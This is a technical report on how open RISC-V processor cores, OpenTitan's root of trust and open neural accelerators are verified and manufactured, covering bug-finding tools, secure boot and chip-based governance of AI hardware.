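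Coverage figures from different papers are hard to compare because each team may count different things. *ReFuzz* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports covering 71% of the branches in BOOM's fourth version. Lyu and colleagues counted multiplexers, the circuits that select one of several signals, and reached 73%.

Formal proof covers every input instead of a sample. Two 64-bit numbers have 2^128 possible combinations, far too many to try, but a proof tool can show that an adder gives the right sum for all of them. The proof covers only the properties engineers wrote down, so if they misread the manual, it can miss a bug. The number of possible states also grows so fast with design size that proving a whole large core correct becomes impractical. As Chen and colleagues explain, engineers mainly use formal methods on individual units and small groups of them.

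Working silicon is the strongest evidence, because it also tests everything that comes after the RTL: the gates, the wiring, the clock speed and the power supply. A chip at 1 GHz also runs as many cycles in a second as an RTL simulator might in days. But a working chip is evidence only for the version and configuration that was manufactured, and its users mostly run ordinary software, so a rare bug can stay hidden for years.

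These kinds of evidence complement each other, but even together they leave gaps. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can still fail when hardware, firmware and power management interact, even if the design reached its coverage targets, passed its formal checks and booted its software in emulation.

### What the four projects publish

The Rocket, BOOM, CVA6 and XiangShan projects all publish their RTL, a list of reported bugs, and enough test software for an outsider to repeat the comparison with a reference model.

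| Core | Reference model | Other published checks |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket | Spike | Berkeley's instruction tests |
| BOOM | Spike | Random C programs from the generator Csmith |
| CVA6 | Spike | A test environment and written test plans |
| XiangShan | NEMU | The DiffTest comparison tool and the xfuzz fuzzing framework |

XiangShan's own team wrote NEMU, which DiffTest compares with the RTL after every completed instruction. None of the four projects offers a formal proof of its whole core. OpenTitan's developers publish a sign-off process with fixed stages, which none of the four projects does.

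The public bug lists are useful because they can be turned into tests. Lyu and colleagues wrote 42 test programs from 37 bug reports on Rocket, BOOM and XiangShan. A vendor of closed cores may share such a list only with its customers. The cores' production records call for more caution, because most of the chips were made from older versions of the code. CVA6's early tape-outs, for instance, are not evidence that its support for virtual machines works, because that support was added later.

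In *Martin Fink’s Ferrite Engineering Lifts the Lid on 'Schrödinger's Instruction'*, written for RISC-V International, De Vile (2026) calls an open core "the path of least resistance" to a chip that works as intended. He is probably right when the alternative is writing a core from scratch, which is the comparison he makes. He also describes free tools from a new member company, one of which checks a core's completed instructions against the RISC-V specification, so a small team can add that check without paying for a licence. But a September 2026 study of CVA6 and XiangShan found that an open core can pass many checks and still contain dozens of bugs.

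### Checking the code against the manual

Jia and colleagues, at Renmin University of China, used the official RISC-V manuals as their standard of correctness instead of a simulator. Their system, VSpector, works in four stages and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to read both the manuals and the RTL. The example for all four stages is HFENCE.GVMA, an instruction that discards the stored address translations of one virtual machine, identified by number.

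1. **Extracting rules.** VSpector splits four manuals, about 296,000 words in total, into sections. The model turns each section into separate rules that make sense on their own. One rule says that HFENCE.GVMA must ignore certain reserved bits above the virtual machine's number. The manuals yielded 5,798 rules, of which 2,400 applied to CVA6 and 3,285 to XiangShan.
2. **Finding the code.** For each rule, the model searches the project's files for the lines that carry it out and cuts away the rest. For one rule about interrupts, it kept 227 lines of a 1,708-line file.
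3. **Looking for violations.** The model judges whether the code breaks the rule, and it can request more code first. For HFENCE.GVMA, it had to look up the width of the number. XiangShan stores 14 bits but compares 16, so two reserved bits take part in the comparison. If software sets one of them, the instruction matches nothing and the old translations stay in place. This stage produced 1,083 suspected violations.
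4. **Auditing the suspicions.** One review searches the manuals for an exception that would permit the behaviour. Another searches the RTL for a reason why the fault could never occur. In one rejected case, XiangShan flagged a page fault that the manual forbids, but a later part of the core always cancelled it. The audit left 217 reports.

Two of the researchers then judged each report independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They accepted 148 of the 217 reports, or 68%. Many of these had the same cause, so they amounted to 73 distinct bugs, of which 42 were new. Of the 69 false alarms, 30 came from misreading the RTL, 24 came from reading the manual too strictly, and 15 described faults that could not arise in practice.

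When the researchers gave the model whole sections of the manual instead of one rule at a time, it found only 34 of the 73 bugs. That is a wide gap, even though the test favoured the rule-by-rule method by using only sections where that method had already found something.

CVA6 had 48 of the bugs and XiangShan had 25, although CVA6 is simpler and has less code. That doesn't prove that XiangShan is better verified, because Jia and colleagues left out its vector instructions, which the XiangShan team plans to rewrite. Nobody knows how many bugs VSpector missed in either core, either.

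The two projects differ more clearly in their records of fixing bugs. By 9 September, XiangShan's developers had fixed 16 of their 25 bugs, including all nine that others had reported or the developers had fixed before the study. CVA6's developers had fixed 18 of 48, and 16 of the 22 bugs known before the study still had no fix. A builder who downloads CVA6 therefore gets a core with known faults and should read the bug list before using it.

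The XiangShan code in the study was the second version of Kunminghu, the same version used in the chips that Bao described. The code dated from March 2026, after the first two of those chips had taped out, so those two may well contain some of the same bugs.

For comparison, the researchers ran DiveFuzz, a leading fuzzer, for 24 hours on each core. It generated about 362,000 programs and found two of the 73 bugs, neither of them new. It also found four bugs that VSpector had not reported, all of which others had already reported. One day is a short run, and the comparison favours VSpector because the 73 bugs come from its own list. Still, more fuzzing would have missed many of the XiangShan bugs because of how the reference model works.

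### A bug that the reference model hides

Processors have counters for events such as cache misses. A profiler, which measures where other software spends its time, can set a counter to overflow after a certain number of events. The overflow should cause an interrupt so that the profiler can record what the processor was doing at that moment.

When a counter overflows, XiangShan sets an overflow flag and sends an interrupt request that lasts one clock cycle. If software writes to the register of pending interrupts in that same cycle, even for a reason unrelated to the counter, the write takes priority and the request is lost. The overflow flag stays set, which prevents the counter from sending another request, so the interrupt never arrives.

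A fuzzer would have to hit the right cycle to trigger this bug, and even then the comparison would not reveal it. NEMU keeps these counters at zero, which the manual allows, so they never overflow. If DiffTest compared the pending-interrupt bit directly, every correct overflow in XiangShan would look like an error. XiangShan's developers avoided these false alarms by having DiffTest copy the bit from the RTL into NEMU. When XiangShan loses the interrupt, the bit is zero on both sides and the check passes. Spike also keeps the counters at zero, so switching to it would not help.

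Jia and colleagues then looked for each of the 25 XiangShan bugs in NEMU's source code. Nine were also in NEMU, so the RTL and the model gave the same wrong result. Seven concerned behaviour that NEMU simplifies or leaves out. The comparison could have caught only the remaining nine, and only with a carefully constructed program. Running more programs through the same comparison would not have exposed the other 16.

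One team maintains both XiangShan and its reference model, NEMU. This probably weakens the comparison, since people who misread a rule may well build the same mistake into both. An analyst who reads that a core "matches its reference model" should ask who wrote the model and what it leaves out.

### Fuzzing results and shared code

SimFuzz, a fuzzer by Lyu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, starts from the 42 programs that had already exposed real bugs. It replaces some instructions with similar ones but leaves the jumps and branches unchanged, so each new program keeps roughly the structure that made the original useful. It then runs each new program on a core's RTL and on a simulator and checks for differences.

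The paper's summary gives 17 bugs, 14 of them new, from tests of Rocket, BOOM and XiangShan. The detailed list is less alarming for the cores:

| Where the bug was | Bugs found | New |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 0 | 0 |
| BOOM | 1 | 0 |
| XiangShan | 4 | 4 |
| NEMU, XiangShan's reference model | 12 | 10 |

Most of the bugs were therefore in a simulator and wouldn't end up in a manufactured chip, but they still matter because they may be hiding bugs in the RTL. Rocket's clean result is mildly encouraging after more than a decade of use, but a clean result from one fuzzer doesn't show that the core is free of bugs.

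One of the four XiangShan bugs was serious. The core accepted only part of the range of values that software uses to select certain control registers, which made RISC-V's newer interrupt system unusable. Another bug made the core record the wrong address after some failed loads. The project has fixed all four. Rocket once had the same fault in the encryption instruction as XiangShan, so separate teams reading the same manual can make the same mistake.

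Cores can also inherit a bug directly. Chen and colleagues built ReFuzz to reuse tests from older cores on newer ones, with a learning algorithm that chooses which tests to keep altering. ReFuzz found a fault in a counter that should record how many instructions the core has completed. Two RISC-V instructions, ECALL and EBREAK, deliberately raise an exception, and according to the manual, the counter should ignore them. Rocket counted them, and so did the third and fourth versions of BOOM, because they use Rocket's module for control registers.

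BOOM also had its own counting fault. The shared module updates the counter two cycles after an instruction completes, but BOOM did not allow for this delay, so some instructions appeared to be counted twice and others not at all. The fourth version of BOOM arranges its multipliers differently, and the researchers found ten more instructions there that triggered the fault.

Reusing a tested module saves a lot of work, and one repair can help several cores. But each project has to adopt the repair, and a module that works in one pipeline must be tested again in another. ReFuzz also found three security flaws in RSD, a 32-bit core, but they have no bearing on Rocket or BOOM.

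### A flaw that reached finished chips

Chips containing the C910 were already on sale when researchers found GhostWrite. This flaw lets an attacker's program bypass the processor's privilege checks, access any part of memory, and control attached devices. Lyu and colleagues trace it to a non-standard instruction that the XuanTie cores support in violation of the RISC-V specification.

The survey *SoK* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) lists RISCVuzz as the tool that found the GhostWrite flaw. RISCVuzz tests finished chips without access to their RTL by comparing their behavior with that of other hardware and emulators. GhostWrite shows that ordinary use reveals little about a chip's security. The affected chips ran Linux and customers' software, but normal programs had no reason to use the faulty instruction in a harmful way.

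It is unclear whether the published C910 code contains the GhostWrite flaw. The code may differ from the commercial version and may not include the faulty unit. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Murali and colleagues settle the question. Until someone looks for the unit in the code, there is no good basis for counting GhostWrite against the download or for assuming the download is safe. A builder who found the unit there could remove or correct it before tape-out, which owners of existing chips can't do.

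### How often commercial chips work the first time

Open cores look less unusual when compared with the rest of the chip industry. Siemens, which sells verification software, regularly surveys chip engineers with the Wilson Research Group. In the survey published in September, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, meaning the first version back from the factory could go into production without another tape-out. The figure was 14.4% in 2024.

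Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* included 320 people working on such chips, so the 5% is about 16 people if everyone answered. Chance could shift the figure by two or three percentage points, much less than the fall since 2024. Processor and AI accelerator projects were especially well represented, so the survey is a reasonable comparison for the designs discussed here. Respondents said verification took roughly half of project time.

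Siemens' older figures for first-silicon success were higher, at about 30% for two decades and 24% in 2022. But Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, and its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against directly comparing results from before and after the change. Part of the apparent decline since 2022 may come from the new sample. Siemens also has a commercial interest in persuading people that verification is hard, although Harry Foster, who presented the results, cautions against blaming the fall on any single cause.

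Smaller designs were less likely to succeed the first time in the 2014 edition of the survey, according to Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017), so a small, simple chip is not necessarily a safer choice. In Siemens' *2024 Wilson Research Group FPGA functional verification trend report*, 87% of FPGA projects let significant bugs into production, though they can correct their logic later.

Commercial processors also ship with faults. Chen and colleagues mention the division bug in Intel's Pentium in 1994 and floating-point bugs that AMD was still reporting in its Zen processors in 2023. Outsiders can't fairly compare the number of bugs in CVA6 with the number in a closed core of the same size, because they don't have the closed core's RTL and so can't run VSpector on it.

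A team that builds a chip around an open core should therefore plan for more than one tape-out, as most commercial teams have to. Some of the 95% of first chips that needed another version might still have been able to boot Linux and run programs. A company may order a new version because the first one uses too much power, fails a safety requirement or has a bug in one feature.

### Which bugs would stop a working machine

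A company that sells processors needs every advertised feature to work for unknown customers, some of whom will run hostile software. Someone who only needs a working machine has a much easier task, because they choose the software, may trust everyone who uses the machine, and can leave a faulty feature switched off.

By this standard, most of the 73 bugs from VSpector are harmless. On a rough count of the published list, about 40 affect virtual machines, debugging hardware, 32-bit versions of CVA6, or optional instructions that make programs smaller. A builder who runs Linux directly on a 64-bit core can do without all of these features. Many of the other bugs make the core report the wrong kind of error, accept an instruction it should reject, or apply a memory protection incorrectly. The memory protection bugs would matter far more to a cloud provider than to a laboratory that runs its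 own code. The lost counter interrupt would spoil a profiler's measurements and little else. None of the 73 bugs makes ordinary integer addition, multiplication or division give a wrong answer.

A few bugs could stop the machine, though. One affected locks, which programs use to avoid changing the same data at once. To take a lock, a program reads a memory location and then writes to it only if nothing else has written there since, and the core reports whether the write succeeded. CVA6 could write to memory and still report failure. The program would then try again, find the lock taken, and perhaps wait forever, even though no other program held it. CVA6's developers have fixed this bug, but older copies still have it. It apparently required a particular delay on the memory bus, so a core could boot Linux many times before it froze.

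Another CVA6 bug involves loads that the core starts before it is clear whether the program will need them. This is safe for ordinary memory but not for some devices, where reading a register changes its contents. When CVA6 checks for such devices, it ignores the address's position within a page, so it can misclassify some locations. The bug was known before VSpector and had no fix in September. A builder could probably avoid it by giving each device whole pages of memory.

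The wrong address XiangShan gives after a failed load also belongs in this group. Linux uses that address to bring in missing data, so an error could crash a program or leave it stuck. BOOM has a known bug in its floating-point unit, which Lyu and colleagues list as unfixed. That bug could be serious if the core itself does scientific calculations, but it would matter less if the core only sends work to an accelerator.

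These bugs have workarounds or repairs because someone found them. The most relevant test for undiscovered bugs is to run the intended software for weeks on an FPGA, in the configuration that will go to the factory. This test will miss faults that appear only at full speed or in the finished layout, but it will exercise the functions the builder needs.

Searching the RTL with a tool like VSpector is now cheap as well. Model usage cost about $370 for CVA6 and $540 for XiangShan, a tiny fraction of the cost of a tape-out. Finding engineers who can judge the results is harder, because nearly a third of the final reports were false alarms and each real bug has to be fixed without introducing another.

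## OpenTitan, an open design in production

OpenTitan is an open root of trust whose published RTL has been made into a chip used in commercially available laptops. Its developers also publish the staged process they use to decide when the code is ready to manufacture, so the project is a good test case for what it takes to turn an open design into a product.

Google started OpenTitan in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, which now maintains it and publishes the code under the Apache 2.0 licence. The first design, Earl Grey, is a separate chip that sits beside a device's main processor. It contains Ibex, a 32-bit RISC-V core with a three-stage pipeline. OpenTitan's datasheet gives a clock speed of 100 MHz, about a fifteenth of what the C910 reached in Fu and colleagues' layouts. Speed matters little because the chip mainly checks signatures and protects keys.

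### What happens when the chip starts

Two parties hold signing keys for each chip. The Silicon Creator is the organisation that installs the first secrets at the factory. The Silicon Owner is whoever controls the chip now. The owner can change during the chip's life, but the creator can't. Each party signs software with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* sets out the sequence:

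1. At power-on, the hardware allows the core to run only the code in its ROM, a memory that nobody can alter after manufacture.
2. The ROM code picks the newer of two stored copies of the next program, ROM_EXT. It computes a hash of that program, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the program changes, and uses it to check the creator's signature. If the check fails, it tries the other copy. If that fails too, the chip does not start.
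3. ROM_EXT checks the owner's first program, the bootloader, in the same way but against the owner's public keys.
4. The bootloader typically checks the owner's main software and then starts it.

The creator can release a new, signed ROM_EXT after the chip goes on sale. A mistake in the ROM is permanent, so the designers keep the ROM code as simple as they can. The current documentation describes the next chip, Earl Grey 2, which uses a newer kind of quantum-resistant signature but keeps the same order of stages.

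During start-up the chip also derives its keys. At the factory, the creator stores a root key that software can never read afterwards. A circuit called the key manager combines it with other values using a one-way function *f*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives the full derivation, which in simplified form is:

- creator key = *f*(root key, ROM hash, life-cycle state, device identifier)
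- intermediate key = *f*(creator key, ROM_EXT hash)
- owner key = *f*(intermediate key, hash of the owner's firmware and settings)

Each key therefore depends on everything that ran before it. If someone changed one bit of ROM_EXT, the chip would derive a different intermediate key and a different owner key, and it could no longer identify itself as a chip running the approved version. Data encrypted with these keys would become unreadable after every update, so the key manager has a second chain of keys for encrypting data. The second chain uses a fixed value from the signed program's header instead of the hash.

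The first chain of keys supports attestation. At the factory, the creator signs a certificate for the chip's identity key. That key signs a certificate for the next stage's key, and so on up to the owner's software. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, a remote party who trusts the creator can follow the certificates back and learn which chip this is, which early software it started, and whether its debugging functions were on. The certificates don't record where the chip is or how much computing it has done.

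None of this would help if anyone could get into the chip with the factory's test equipment. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes how the chip prevents this. A new chip starts in a raw state and does almost nothing. A secret token moves it to a test state, where engineers can run code and use every debugging function. Another token moves it to the production state, which turns debugging off. The chip records its state in write-once memory, so it can never return to an earlier state.

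If a chip comes back faulty, the creator can move it to a repair state that turns debugging on again. The hardware first erases the owner's software and data. The life-cycle state is also an input to the creator key, so the chip can no longer derive the keys it used in production.

### From announcement to Chromebooks

The project went public in November 2019 with partners including Western Digital and ETH Zurich, according to Halfacree's *OpenTitan, the Open Source Hardware Root-of-Trust, is Shipping Now in Commercial Chromebooks*. OpenTitan's own timeline lists an RTL freeze in June 2023, a tape-out later that year, and validated chips by February 2024. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, began production in February 2025. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale.

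After the first samples, the team did a separate tape-out for production, according to lowRISC's *Releases* page. For this version, the team reduced the chip's area and removed one layer of data scrambling from its memories, among other changes. Given Siemens' survey results, a second tape-out was to be expected, though the team may have planned for two from the start.

Deployment also took longer than Google expected. In February 2025, Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* forecast that the chip would be in Chromebooks that year and in data centres "shortly after". In March 2026, Google expected the data-centre chips "later this year". It is unclear whether that has happened. lowRISC's website lists the chip as in production for Google's data centres, but the listing apparently predates Google's March post, which described the work as still under way. As of early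 December 2026, Chromebooks are the only clearly documented use in a finished product.

Google reports seven years of work and more than 275 code contributors, but gives no headcount or budget. The number of contributors is a poor substitute for a headcount, since someone who fixed one typo counts the same as a full-time engineer. The number of changes, which is more informative, grew from 2,500 at the public launch to over 29,200 in March 2026. That is roughly 80 a week for more than six years, a pace a small university group could hardly keep up.

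### How the project decides that a design is ready

OpenTitan consists of several dozen blocks, such as an encryption unit, a timer and a serial port. Each block has one grade for its design and another for its verification, which OpenTitan's guide to development stages defines roughly as follows:

| Grade | Design (D) | Verification (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | RTL does not work yet | Engineers are writing the test plan and test environment |
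| 1 | Works, but lacks some features | Test environment runs; some planned tests are missing |
| 2 | All features present | All planned tests exist; coverage still has gaps |
| 2S | Defences against attack present | Tests cover those defences |
| 3 | Known bugs fixed and automatic code checks clean | Tests complete, with a reason for each remaining gap |

A block's maintainers propose each promotion as a change to a public file, so other contributors can object. The project's technical committee decides on final sign-off after a review of the RTL, the test plan, the coverage and the software that controls the block.

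OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions* also sets milestones for the whole chip. The team freezes the RTL when every block has reached D3 and V2S, and makes a final release when every block has reached D3 and V3. Project leads may change these rules, and they probably did for the first chip. On OpenTitan's *Hardware* page in late November 2026, only five of the 35 listed blocks had reached V3 in any version, and many others were at V2S.

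A builder should also be careful about which version to download. According to the page, version 2.0.1 of the block that computes keyed hashes reached D3 and V3, but version 2.1.0, which has new features, is back at D2 and V1. The latest code is therefore a mixture of finished and unfinished blocks, while the code for the shipped chip is in a separate branch.

Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run every night. Code coverage and functional coverage (how many of the planned situations the tests produce) are both above 90%, for individual blocks and for the whole chip. Google says this meets the highest industry standards. Slides from the processor company Arm, by Chattar (2020), set a somewhat higher target of 95% of lines and branches, with an explanation for everything the tests miss. Google gives only a minimum, so OpenTitan's actual figures may be as high. OpenTitan's sign-off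 review also requires engineers to close or formally excuse every gap in code coverage.

The project publishes its failures too. In one nightly report on the development code, lowRISC lists a pass rate of 85% for the whole-chip tests at grade V2 and 60% for those at V3. The report also shows failures in all 15 tests of whether the chip always checks its firmware's signature. Each of these stopped within about 20 seconds, while the start-up tests that passed took more than half an hour, so the failed tests most likely never got going. An outsider can infer this only because the report gives running times as well as results, and few commercial chipmakers publish anything like it.

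Simulation is one of three kinds of testing. Engineers also run the complete design on more than a dozen FPGA boards, and later run the same tests on sample chips, according to lowRISC's *How we run CI for our open source silicon projects*. In January 2026 lowRISC announced an open-source correctness proof for Ibex. Ibex is far smaller than a core like BOOM, which makes such a proof much easier.

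### What the manufacturer still supplies

The public code is enough to simulate OpenTitan or run it on an FPGA. A company that wants its own chip has to add the following:

| Part | What is public | What the manufacturer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Digital logic | RTL, test plans and tests | Gate library and layout |
| Clocks, resets and sensors | Simulation models | Working analogue circuits |
| Memories | Stand-ins for simulation | Ready-made memory blocks for its factory's process |
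| Keys | Instructions for deriving and installing them | The secrets, the certificates and a secure facility |
| Tests on finished chips | Test software | Sample chips, test rigs and results |
| Certification | Documentation | Laboratory evaluation and a certificate |

The digital logic cannot start without the analogue circuits, because OpenTitan's specification for the shipped chip assigns all clocks and resets to a block called the Analog Sensor Top. The public version of this block only imitates its behaviour for simulation. Open Se Cura's *Signoff Checklist*, a copy of OpenTitan's checklist in a related Google repository, allows stand-ins for the memories and models of the analogue parts during early development.

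Some of the engineering knowledge is private as well. The milestone rules keep the final tape-out checklist confidential by default. lowRISC does not immediately publish its test results from sample chips, because commercial certification requires confidentiality, and it is not allowed to share logs from some of its commercial simulators. In January 2026 it introduced cheaper membership tiers that give companies access to internal project material and expertise. According to Business Weekly's *Adopting secure hardware now easier, faster and more affordable, lowRISC reveals* (2026), this should reduce the time and effort it takes to reach production and certification. Although the licence is free, a company that wants to manufacture the design may therefore find it worth paying for help.

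The manufacturer also has to get the chip certified, because a laboratory must examine a particular chip and not only its RTL. lowRISC describes OpenTitan as "designed for certification" under US and international standards, which is a weaker claim than saying it is certified. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) mentions "security certified" designs but does not name a certificate.

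The EU's Cyber Resilience Act divides responsibility in a similar way. lowRISC expects to have the lighter duties of an open-source steward, while a company that sells a product containing the design takes on most of the compliance work. That company must also tell lowRISC about any flaws it finds in the design and share its fixes.

### What governance features could take from OpenTitan

Most of the proposed governance features need a chip to prove something to an outsider. A location ping needs a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine. A usage licence or a compute report needs software that the chip's owner can't quietly replace. OpenTitan provides open, tested circuits for protecting keys, checking software and attesting to it. It does not count an accelerator's operations or limit its use, so engineers would have to design those functions and connect them to OpenTitan.

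Publishing the design does not reveal the secret keys. A company that manufactures its own OpenTitan chips becomes their Silicon Creator and installs its own keys. Those chips would work, but their certificates would not trace back to a manufacturer that a regulator recognised. The regulator could tell them apart from approved chips if it asked for attestation. But the licence does not require a builder to include a root of trust at all.

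Control of the software is a harder problem. OpenTitan lets an owner sign everything that runs after ROM_EXT, and Google presents this as an advantage because the owner no longer needs another party to co-sign updates. The flexHEG proposal by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues relies on this co-signing so that no single party can change the rules. If engineers put a usage limit in the owner's software, the owner could remove it in the next update. A limit in ROM_EXT would bind the owner, but everyone would have to trust the creator, who can sign a new version alone. A flexHEG based on OpenTitan would therefore need a different signing system.

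A governance chip might also face a well-funded attacker with physical access, and OpenTitan has had some testing against such attackers. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, examined both sample and production chips for its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*. It exposed the silicon, used lasers to cause errors, and tried to recover keys from physical traces such as the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

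Fraunhofer AISEC evaluated the chip with Google and lowRISC. The institute says the work identified important vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip, but its summary doesn't describe them or state whether the production chip resisted every attack. The high-assurance certificate it mentions belongs to the institute's laboratory, not the chip. The results are encouraging for use in a laptop, but they don't show that the chip could withstand attacks by a determined state.

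OpenTitan's success is also weak evidence of whether volunteers or a small company could produce an AI accelerator of similar quality. The chip is small and slow, and a wealthy company that wanted to use it stayed with the project for seven years. Google argues that the same methods would suit other open designs. That seems plausible for the sign-off process, but someone would still have to pay for the engineers.

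### Roots of trust inside data-centre chips

Earl Grey is also limited as a tool for governing AI hardware because it is a separate chip from the processor it protects. Its reply to a location ping would show where Earl Grey was, but a regulator would also need assurance that the accelerator was still next to it. Building the root of trust into the accelerator's silicon would tie the two together much more closely.

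OpenTitan's Darjeeling version goes inside a larger system-on-chip. Rivos, a California company that designs RISC-V server chips, announced in October 2025 that it had installed keys in a root of trust based on Darjeeling. This is good evidence that the integrated version works in silicon, though it doesn't show that a product is on sale. Work on Peppermint, a smaller version for devices such as smart glasses, began in August 2026, according to WBOC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs*.

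Caliptra is a separate open root of trust, designed for data-centre processors from the start. Google's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification* (2023) names AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the companies behind it. It began at the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, and moved to the CHIPS Alliance, which also hosts Rocket. Like Darjeeling, it is a block that a company adds to its own chip. It gives the chip an identity, records which firmware the chip started, and lets the chip attest to that record. Engineers are adapting some of OpenTitan's blocks for Caliptra, so the work on OpenTitan may reach AI chips through it.

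OpenTitan has the better public record of a finished product, but Caliptra's backers sell or buy most of the world's AI accelerators. Their support makes Caliptra a likely way for an open root of trust to reach those accelerators, though it does not show which chips already contain one. In March 2026 Google said only that Caliptra "can be integrated" into data-centre chips and named no product that includes it. An analyst would need the manufacturer to confirm whether a particular accelerator does.

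## Comparing the open neural accelerators

A neural accelerator does its arithmetic in multiply-accumulate (MAC) units. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Matrix multiplication consists entirely of these steps, so an accelerator is mostly a block of MAC units and the memory that supplies them with data. The open designs differ in how they arrange the units, what else they can compute, and how much working software comes with them.

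### A matrix multiplication on a 4 by 4 array

In a systolic array, the MAC units sit in a grid and pass numbers to their neighbours on every clock cycle. Google's TPU chips and many Gemmini designs work this way.

Suppose a 4 by 4 array has to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices, A and B. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the result is

c(i,j) = a(i,1)·b(1,j) + a(i,2)·b(2,j) + a(i,3)·b(3,j) + a(i,4)·b(4,j)

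Each of the 16 units computes one entry, which takes four MACs, so the full product takes 64. The rows of A enter the grid from the left and move one unit to the right per cycle. The columns of B enter from the top and move one unit down per cycle. Each row of A starts one cycle after the row above it, and each column of B starts one cycle after the column to its left. As a result, a(i,k) and b(k,j) arrive at unit (i,j) together, in cycle i + j + k − 2.

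The last column of this table follows the unit in row 2, column 3, when row 2 of A is (1, 2, 0, 3) and column 3 of B is (4, 1, 5, 2).

| Cycle | Units working | Unit in row 2, column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Waiting |
| 2 | 3 | Waiting |
| 3 | 6 | Waiting |
| 4 | 10 | 1 × 4, total 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 × 1, total 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 × 5, total 6 |
| 7 | 10 | 3 × 2, total 12 |
| 8 | 6 | Finished |
| 9 | 3 | Finished |
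| 10 | 1 | Finished |

The array reads each of the 32 input numbers from memory once. If neighbouring units didn't pass numbers to each other, the 64 MACs would need 128 reads. However, the units could have done 160 MACs in the ten cycles, so they were busy only 40% of the time. They are busier on longer sums. A sum of *K* products takes *K* + 6 cycles on this array, so when *K* is 4,096, as it is in parts of the language model Llama 3 8B, the units are busy more than 99% of the time.

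A matrix with few rows causes a problem that is harder to fix. A language model writing text for one user produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so A has a single row and only the top row of units is used. That is at best a quarter of a 4 by 4 array, and less than 1% of a 128 by 128 array like the one in Google's TPU v3. *Sangam* (2025), a proposal for putting arithmetic units next to memory, uses many small 8 by 8 arrays to handle these matrices. Operators of large machines usually serve many users together in a batch, which gives A more rows.

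### NVDLA

Nvidia published NVDLA in 2017. The design came from Xavier, Nvidia's chip for cars, according to CNX Software's *NVIDIA Unveils Open Source Hardware NVDLA Deep Learning Accelerator*. NVDLA performs inference, which means running an already trained network. Nvidia designed it for image recognition, where most of the computation is convolution, which slides small filters over an image and computes a sum of products at every position.

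NVDLA's convolution pipeline doesn't pass numbers from unit to unit as a systolic array does. It works in five steps:

1. A memory reader copies part of the image and the filters' weights (the numbers that training produced) into an on-chip buffer of 512 kilobytes.
2. A sequencer picks out the values for the next cycle.
3. In 16-bit mode, the MAC block takes 64 values from one position in the image and multiplies them by the matching weights of 16 filters. A tree of adders then sums the 64 products for each filter.
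4. Accumulators add up the sums from successive cycles until each output is complete.
5. Other circuits add a constant, apply a simple non-linear function, and shrink the image by pooling, which might keep only the largest of several neighbouring values.

These figures are for the full version, which has a fixed rate of 2,048 8-bit or 1,024 16-bit MACs per cycle, according to Nvidia's *NVDLA Open Source Hardware, version 1.0*. At 1 GHz, the 8-bit rate would give about 4 trillion operations per second, since engineers count each MAC as two operations. A small version for cheap devices has 64 8-bit MACs and no floating-point arithmetic.

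The download is fairly complete. Nvidia lists Verilog RTL, a software model of the hardware, Linux drivers, test benches and test suites. The compiler translates a trained network into commands for the accelerator. Nvidia opened the compiler's source code in September 2019, two years after the hardware, according to SiFive's *NVDLA Deep Learning Inference Compiler is Now Open Source* (2019).

NVDLA has the best production record of the three older designs. SiFive wrote that the same accelerator shipped in Nvidia's Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer module for robots, with a peak efficiency of 7.9 trillion operations per second per watt. StarFive's JH7100, a RISC-V chip for small computers, also contains an NVDLA engine. These products show that the architecture works in silicon. They are weaker evidence of what an outsider can achieve with the downloaded design, because Nvidia paired the accelerator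 with its own memory system and software.

The hardware comes under Nvidia's own royalty-free licence, so a company should have a lawyer read it before building a product. The compiler uses an ordinary BSD licence, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA's Latest Open-Source Project Is Their NVDLA Deep Learning Compiler*.

Nobody seems to maintain NVDLA's public hardware code any more. When Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, checked the repository in November 2024, the last change dated from March 2022 and 200 issues were open. Nvidia had promised in its *NVDLA Primer* that development would be open after the first release. Researchers still use the design. In *Bare-Metal RISC-V + NVDLA SoC for Efficient Deep Learning Inference*, Kumar, Kumar M and colleagues (2025) connected it to a small commercial RISC-V core and generated programs that run without an operating system. A builder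 who chooses NVDLA today should expect to fix any bugs alone.

### VTA

The University of Washington released VTA in July 2018, according to SIGARCH's *Tool Release* (2018). Its designers wanted an accelerator that compiler researchers could change together with the compiler, so they kept the hardware simple and gave software control over the timing.

VTA has a unit that fetches instructions and three units that carry them out. The load unit copies inputs and weights from main memory into on-chip buffers. The compute unit has one circuit that multiplies matrices and another that handles additions, maximums and shifts. The store unit copies results back to main memory.

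The three units run at the same time and coordinate by signaling each other. For example, while the compute unit multiplies one block of a matrix, the load unit can fetch the next. The load unit signals the compute unit when the new block is ready, and the compute unit signals back when it has finished with the old block, so that the load unit can overwrite it. The compiler determines where each signal goes. If it places them well, the MAC units rarely wait for memory.

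In its standard configuration, VTA multiplies 8-bit integers on a 16 by 16 block of MAC units and adds the products into 32-bit totals. It performs 256 MACs per cycle, or about 51 billion operations per second at the 100 MHz typical of a low-cost FPGA board, counting each MAC as two operations. Its developers focused on FPGAs, and no well-known chip has been built from it.

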